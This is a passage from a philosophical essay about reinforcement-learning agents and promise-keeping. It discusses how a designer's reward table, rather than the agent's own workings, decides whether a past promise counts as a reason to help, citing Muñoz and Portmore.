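One way to test these readings is to keep the record and reverse the rewards, so that helping after a promise earns −1 and resting earns 0. The equivalence theorem still applies, but the agent now breaks every promise. The record allows a promise to count in favour of helping, but the rewards determine whether it does. This is also true of an agent that learns from experience which past events matter, since it discovers that promises affect its rewards because whoever supplied the rewards made them depend on promises.

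But the designer need not have a backward-looking reason. Someone who thinks promises matter only because people rely on them could write the same table, treating the bit for "promised" as evidence that a friend is now counting on help. One could test which view a designer holds by offering to replace the bit with a perfect measurement of what the friend expects. If the designer accepts, they were using the past as evidence, as with the patient's last pill. But a designer who still wants a penalty for breaking a promise to a companion who has since died on a desert island thinks the promise itself matters, or at least the fact of breaking it.

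Muñoz and Portmore disagree over those last two possibilities, and how the agent works doesn't settle the question. During training, the agent compares expected future rewards, which looks like the pursuit of outcomes. But the policy it ends up with may be just a table with the entry "at home, promised: help". An agent that follows this table checks whether it promised and helps if it did, without considering any outcome.
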